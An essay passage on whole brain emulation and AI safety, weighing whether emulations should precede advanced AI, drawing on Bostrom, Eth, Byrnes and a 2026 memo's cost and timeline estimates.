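An emulation whose values never changed would preserve one person's values, not humanity's. *3. Uploading* criticises the assumption that a human emulation would automatically serve human interests because it had human desires. People with human desires have always robbed and oppressed one another, which is why we have locks and police. The nurse wants the best for her daughter, but another mother's emulation would want the same university place for her own child. If one person believed in God and another did not, perfect emulations of them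 would also disagree.

The choice of whom to copy would therefore matter a great deal. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, reports that Hanson expects only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, to supply the brains for clans of billions or even trillions of emulations. He thinks this would provide all the variety in values that the emulation economy needed. But so small a group could leave out most of the variety among billions of living people. Choosing people for one quality also tends to select for others. A committee that wanted skilled philosophers, for example, would probably choose a much higher proportion of atheists than the general population has, and few people like the nurse.

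*3. Uploading* proposes that a person and all of their copies should share a single vote. Without such a rule, a clan of a trillion copies could outvote everyone else on Earth, and elections would depend on whatever trait had led employers to copy its founder. The rule would not limit the clan's wealth, and the essay leaves open how copies should divide their vote. If the nurse's copies lived apart for twenty years and half of them stopped believing in God, they might no longer agree on how to cast it.

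## Does it matter whether emulation comes before or after advanced AI?

We may never need to settle how emulations should vote, because other kinds of AI may arrive first and leave emulations little to do. Many people who worry about advanced AI have hoped emulations would come first. An engineer who wants a powerful AI to act as the nurse would has to tell it what the nurse cares about, and no one knows how to write all that down, but an emulation of the nurse wouldn't need to be told. If emulations came first, the first machine minds to surpass people might already care about people.

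### Workers, starting points and references

Supporters of this idea have three different uses in mind, and each needs something different from the technology.

| Use | What the emulation would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted worker | Work on making AI safe, or do jobs that people would otherwise give to AI | High speed, low running costs, and values that last through years of work |
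| Starting point | Become more intelligent through changes to its own brain model | Values that survive every change |
| Reference | Show researchers, or an AI, what a person values | Very accurate values, though it could run slowly |

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that emulated researchers could serve as trusted workers. She imagines an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If that country reaches emulation first and runs its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures before anyone catches up.

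This advantage depends almost entirely on speed. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI estimates that the first emulations could run at most about five times faster than a brain, which would turn four years into 20 years of thinking time. A country with a six-month lead would gain only two and a half years.

Salamon doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can probably design it sooner. So people would have to deal with AGI either way, and emulation could only change who was around to deal with it.

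### Bostrom's two transitions

Bostrom examined the question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He compared emulation with AI that engineers design from scratch and with neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying anyone's brain. He thought neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three, because it would be messier than a designed system and would lack the compassion that might come with a copied person.

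According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom objects to each of the usual arguments for emulation. People know how human minds behave, but they know much less about modified ones, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand. Emulations might inherit human values, but that could require a more exact copy than useful work would, and humans are often not very nice. The rise of emulations might be slower than that of AI, which would give people more time to react but would also give rivals time to catch up, and Bostrom would rather not have several competing powers with this technology.

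His main worry was that emulation would add a dangerous transition without removing the later one to AI. Let a be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and b the chance when AI follows them. Then

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose, using invented figures, that going straight to designed AI carries a 20 per cent risk. If emulations add a 5 per cent risk but cut the later risk from AI to 12 per cent, the total is 16.4 per cent, and developing emulation first is safer. If they cut the later risk only to 18 per cent, the total is 22.1 per cent, and developing emulation first is more dangerous. Bostrom saw some reasons to expect emulation to reduce the later risk. A new AI would have less of an advantage over emulations that were already fast and numerous, and the group that led in emulation might have time to build AI without rivals close behind.

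However, an emulation project may produce something else. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicts that scanning and modelling would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before a faithful one, and that the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before either. In the example, if neuromorphic AI carried a 30 per cent risk, attempting emulation would be worthwhile only if the chance of spillover were below about 26 per cent.

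Bostrom therefore argued that promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI by themselves, worries little about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts most of this analysis but favours developing emulation first. He thinks that a team of clever, decent emulations would be better than living people at building safe AI, and that psychiatrists could screen them for antisocial tendencies, which they could not do with an unfamiliar machine. He describes safety as following a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain. Safety first falls, because the AI is messier, then rises steeply when the AI is very close to an exact copy, because human values come with the copy.

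Eth sketched the curve without measurements to support it. He places a model of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, so they might fall in the dip. Eth also relies on Hanson's estimate that emulations would think about 1,000 times faster than people. A psychiatric interview might miss a fault that appears late, like the one in patients who began to gamble long after starting a dopamine drug.

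### Which research to speed up

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the underlying research happens. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slow, because its effects would be more gradual. According to the memo, each emulation would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips, so all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. If the method first worked decades later, there could be millions within months.

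Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there would be more emulations at the start. They put great weight on computer security. If thieves can't easily steal computing time, emulation is comparatively safe, and publishing the methods openly makes it safer. But if computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may make things worse. They lean tentatively towards the more hopeful view. Security would also matter to an emulation itself, since someone who broke into its computer could copy it or change what it loved.

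Most work towards emulation also helps brain-like AI. Salamon lists three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and notes that all three would speed up both. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, thinks that wiring maps may be an exception. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.)

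Byrnes theorizes, without claiming a consensus, that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply our social instincts, among other things. If researchers work out the learning parts first, someone could build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it feel anything like compassion. He would much prefer that researchers understand the instincts first, but he says nearly all those with a talent for algorithms now study the learning parts.

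A map of the cortex mainly records what the brain has learned, so Byrnes expects it to reveal little about how learning works. Cheap maps would be much more helpful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of odd, small circuits with particular jobs. Few researchers trace one of these circuits unless it bears on a common disease. Cheap maps would also improve emulation's chances of arriving before brain-like AI. If complete human connectomes were already available when someone worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI. With luck and very good secrecy, there might even be a few years when emulations existed but brain-like AI did not.

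Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy" to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A commenter who worked on the fruit fly map thought that even a mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic, and nobody has finished a mouse map yet. Byrnes's argument also fits brain-like AI best. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they transformed the world. If they don't level off, what researchers learn from the hypothalamus will have to work in machines built very differently from a brain.

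Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, hope that maps of the deep-brain circuits behind reward, self-control and sociability would help engineers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training. They say current methods, which rely heavily on people giving a model's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, may leave its internal drives untouched. We don't know whether a circuit that makes mammals look after their young has any useful counterpart in a language model. If it does, engineers could use brains as a reference without emulating anybody. The maps would show how people in general come to care about each other, but not that the nurse loves this particular girl.

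Efforts to change the order deliberately are still small. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes a meeting in Berkeley in May 2024, where about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders discussed whether they could speed up brain technology enough to have safe software minds in time for AGI. They compared four approaches:

- High-fidelity emulation, which aims at a detailed digital copy of a brain.
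- Low-fidelity emulation, which would accept less detail in return for speed and lower cost.
- Brain-computer interfaces, implants that connect living people to machines.
- "Prosocial" approaches, which would build findings about empathy and self-modelling into AI.

Foresight Institute, which organised the meeting and funds such research, acknowledges that there was no agreement on the best path, or on how much money and time each would need. It considers implants a slow, expensive and risky way to make AGI safe. The low-fidelity route is attractive because it might be quick, but it would save time by leaving things out. That is a problem for anyone who cares about values, because the result could easily be the distorted mind that Bostrom expected.

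### Could the research do more harm than good?

One 2026 argument holds that research aimed at emulation is harmful by default, although its author thinks that a finished emulation would be well worth the risk. It goes roughly like this:

1. Progress will be gradual, so researchers will be able to make partial emulations long before they can make a whole one.
2. If those partial emulations are not powerful, the project hasn't got very far. If they are, they will help anyone who is building AI.
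3. AI companies are better than emulation researchers at turning such findings into products, and a project this large could not keep them secret.
4. So the research will speed up dangerous AI unless it succeeds completely, which is unlikely.

The author thinks that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be bad. Leaving out the brain's learning rules would avoid much of the danger, but the author thinks the resulting frozen emulation would be about as useful as a language model. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make things worse, since it tends to add ability without humanity.

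Much depends on whether a partial emulation is useful. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compares copying a brain to picking the lock on a box of someone else's advanced technology, where better lockpicks yield nothing until the box opens and everything inside becomes available at once. If she is right, AI companies could take little from partial emulations, though the sudden jump at the end would pose a different danger. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that learning a few principles from the brain and copying it in detail lie on a continuum. He expects AI progress to speed up as people learn more from brains, which makes emulation itself less likely to be the breakthrough.

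Experience so far doesn't show which of them is right. The 2026 memo attributes about 3 per cent of future AI progress to neuroscience and estimates that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience funding. Multiplied together, these figures imply that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by less than a day for each year left before AGI. But the 3 per cent comes largely from a period when neuroscientists understood little about how brains learn, and the net-harm argument is about what would happen if they came to understand a lot.

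Small projects therefore probably do little damage, and mapping the brain looks safer than working out its learning rules. The net-harm argument also comes with the caveat that connectomics may be an exception. The risk from learning rules is unfortunate for the nurse, because the rules that would be most useful to an AI company are the ones her emulation would need to come to love a grandchild.

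### AGI dates and emulation dates

By autumn 2026, forecasts for AGI and for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, ranged from 2027 to the end of the 22nd century. The online explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* lists Hanson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among those who expect AGI to take a long time, perhaps more than a century. It also gives 2064 as Sandberg's median date for emulation. The table compares some of these forecasts.

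| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| AGI: median of 59 people in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Even odds by 2033 |
| AGI: author of the 2026 memo | Probably 2031–2036, and by about 2046 |
| Superintelligence: Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2026 | 10% chance by 2027, 90% by 2195 |
| Superintelligence: Eli Lifland, January 2026 | 10% chance by 2028, 90% by 2165 |
| Human emulation: Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
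| Human emulation: Sandberg | Median of 2064 |
| Human emulation: 312 neuroscientists | Median of about 2125 |

Most of these dates put AGI well before emulation. The 59 people may not be typical, since those who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers. Kokotajlo and Lifland are also known for expecting AI to advance quickly, yet each gives a one in ten chance that superintelligence won't arrive before 2165, four decades after the median neuroscientist expects emulation. So emulation could still come first, although a war or ban that delayed AI that long might also delay brain research.

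### If emulation comes second

The memo predicts that AGI will come before emulation and estimates how quickly AGI could then produce one. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for some physical steps. Neurons grown for experiments on learning rules take one to three months to mature, and researchers would then want a successful mouse emulation before they scanned a human brain. The memo says six months might be enough if everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but that more than a year is more likely. Scanning faster takes more machines, so a scan that needs 16,000 microscopes for a year would need 192,000 to finish in a month.

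A year seems like a minimum, especially for someone who wants their values copied. Emulated mice could run through several years of experience quickly, but the living mice used for comparison could not. In people, problems with a reward system can take two years to appear. An AI that was confident in its own models might skip that wait, and the person being emulated would have to trust it.

The memo estimates that an emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of work, depending on its speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper computing wouldn't close the gap with AI, because AI would become cheaper too. This is a strong argument against using emulations as ordinary workers. It also undermines Byrnes's suggestion that other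 forms of AGI would be easier to ban if emulations did the jobs AGI would have done.

Cost matters less for a few important decisions. Emulating one trusted person's judgement for a thousand hours would cost at most $40 million, which is small compared with what companies spend on AI. But the living nurse could give the same judgement for her usual wages, so an emulation would be worth the money only if the work needed its speed or several identical copies of her.

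The memo also gives reasons to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Engineers can inspect a language model's internal states in detail, they will have spent far more effort on training and testing it, and a slightly faulty emulation might behave like someone who was drunk or insane. These reasons may hold for a well-designed AI, but people wanted emulations partly in case nobody learned to design one. The comparison therefore leaves out the situation in which an emulation would be most useful.

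A harder practical objection to making an emulation steadily more intelligent is that better AI would already exist by the time the work began, and everyone would have to leave that AI unimproved while the emulation caught up. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger change. This step of the memo's argument seems sound. Someone who started with an exact copy of the nurse would have little reason to expect the resulting superintelligence to still care about her patients.

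Instead of an emulation, researchers could use language models as a reference for human values, since these have learned from a vast amount of human writing, or they could question living people, which doesn't require killing them. The tests of digital twins suggest that language models are poor substitutes for individuals, especially in new situations. Living people are a much better alternative to emulation. A researcher who wants to know whether the nurse would forgive her brother can ask her, then wait and see whether she does.

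Unlike a living person, an emulation could be run repeatedly from the same starting point. Researchers could start ten copies from that point, give each a different book about forgiveness, and see how many wrote to the brother. If nine did, forgiving him would seem to follow from what she already valued, but if five did, there might be no single answer to what she would want after further thought. However, it is hard to see how researchers could get these results in time to guide the first AGI.

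### Time to reflect

The memo is about reducing danger while AGI and superintelligence are being developed, and doesn't discuss what emulations might be good for later. One possible later use is in a long reflection, in which people would put off irreversible decisions until they had thought carefully about what to value. Eth connects emulation with Eliezer Yudkowsky's similar proposal that an AGI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Eth suggests that a well-coordinated group of emulations from different cultures could begin to show what that would be.

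Cost would not rule this out. At five times human speed, an emulation could think for a century in 20 years, and at today's prices the computing would cost about $7 billion. The memo's author worries more that reflection is the hardest thing to emulate accurately, to speed up and to check. A copy could stay faithful to the nurse for a week and still, after a century, reach conclusions she would never have reached. Nobody could tell by comparing it with her, because she would not have lived that long. Its values might also drift without good reasons, as they could in any long-running emulation.

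However, there would be less hurry if AGI had already arrived safely. Researchers could spend decades improving their emulations before giving much weight to the emulations' conclusions. They could also ask living people to reflect at the same time, and look into where the two groups disagreed. Another use for emulation, which the memo leaves out, is to serve the nurse's wish to go on loving her daughter. That use doesn't depend on whether her emulation is cheaper or wiser than an AI.

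### A slowdown, or a faster neuroscience

A long pause in AI development would give emulation its best chance of coming first. The memo's author thinks emulation research could matter much for safety only under a worldwide moratorium, and puts the chance of a world in which emulations are useful and countries agree to stop at about 1 per cent. Suppose that such a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulations need T months, and that earlier research brings them forward by D months. The chance that those D months make the difference is about

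h × D × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, that is, when the moratorium lasts on average as long as the emulations take. The paper assumes that T is 12 months and that $100 million saves 0.3 months, which gives at most 0.9 per cent.

But the 12-month figure assumes help from AGI, which a moratorium might forbid. If emulation took 20 years instead, research that saved one year would make the difference in at most about 1.8 per cent of cases. The benefit would be larger, but governments would have to keep their agreement for about two decades. The agreement would also have to cover neuromorphic AI, or the pause could move the race from computer science to neuroscience.

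AI short of AGI could speed up emulation. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the next progress in mapping synapses, through better simulations and models that predict what neural circuits do. They also expect it to change what counts as "understanding" a brain. If a model predicts a circuit's behaviour accurately, researchers may accept it without being able to explain how it works. That might be enough to copy a person, since Sandberg and Bostrom did not think emulation required understanding the whole brain. But accepting unexplained models would also make it harder to notice if one had learned a useful substitute for what the human brain does. A slowdown that restricted these AI tools would delay emulation as well as AGI.

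The nurse might not choose the safest order. If AGI arrived in 2033, went well, and was soon used to develop emulation, her emulation might first run in about 2035, when her daughter would be 25. If emulation had to come first, without AGI's help, her daughter might be old or dead by the time it ran. Bostrom recognises that people who give special weight to those now alive have a reason to favour speed, because most of them will otherwise die before the technology can save them. But according to the reading group's summary, once such people have a reasonable chance of a very long life, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe. The nurse would also be risking her daughter's life as well as her own.
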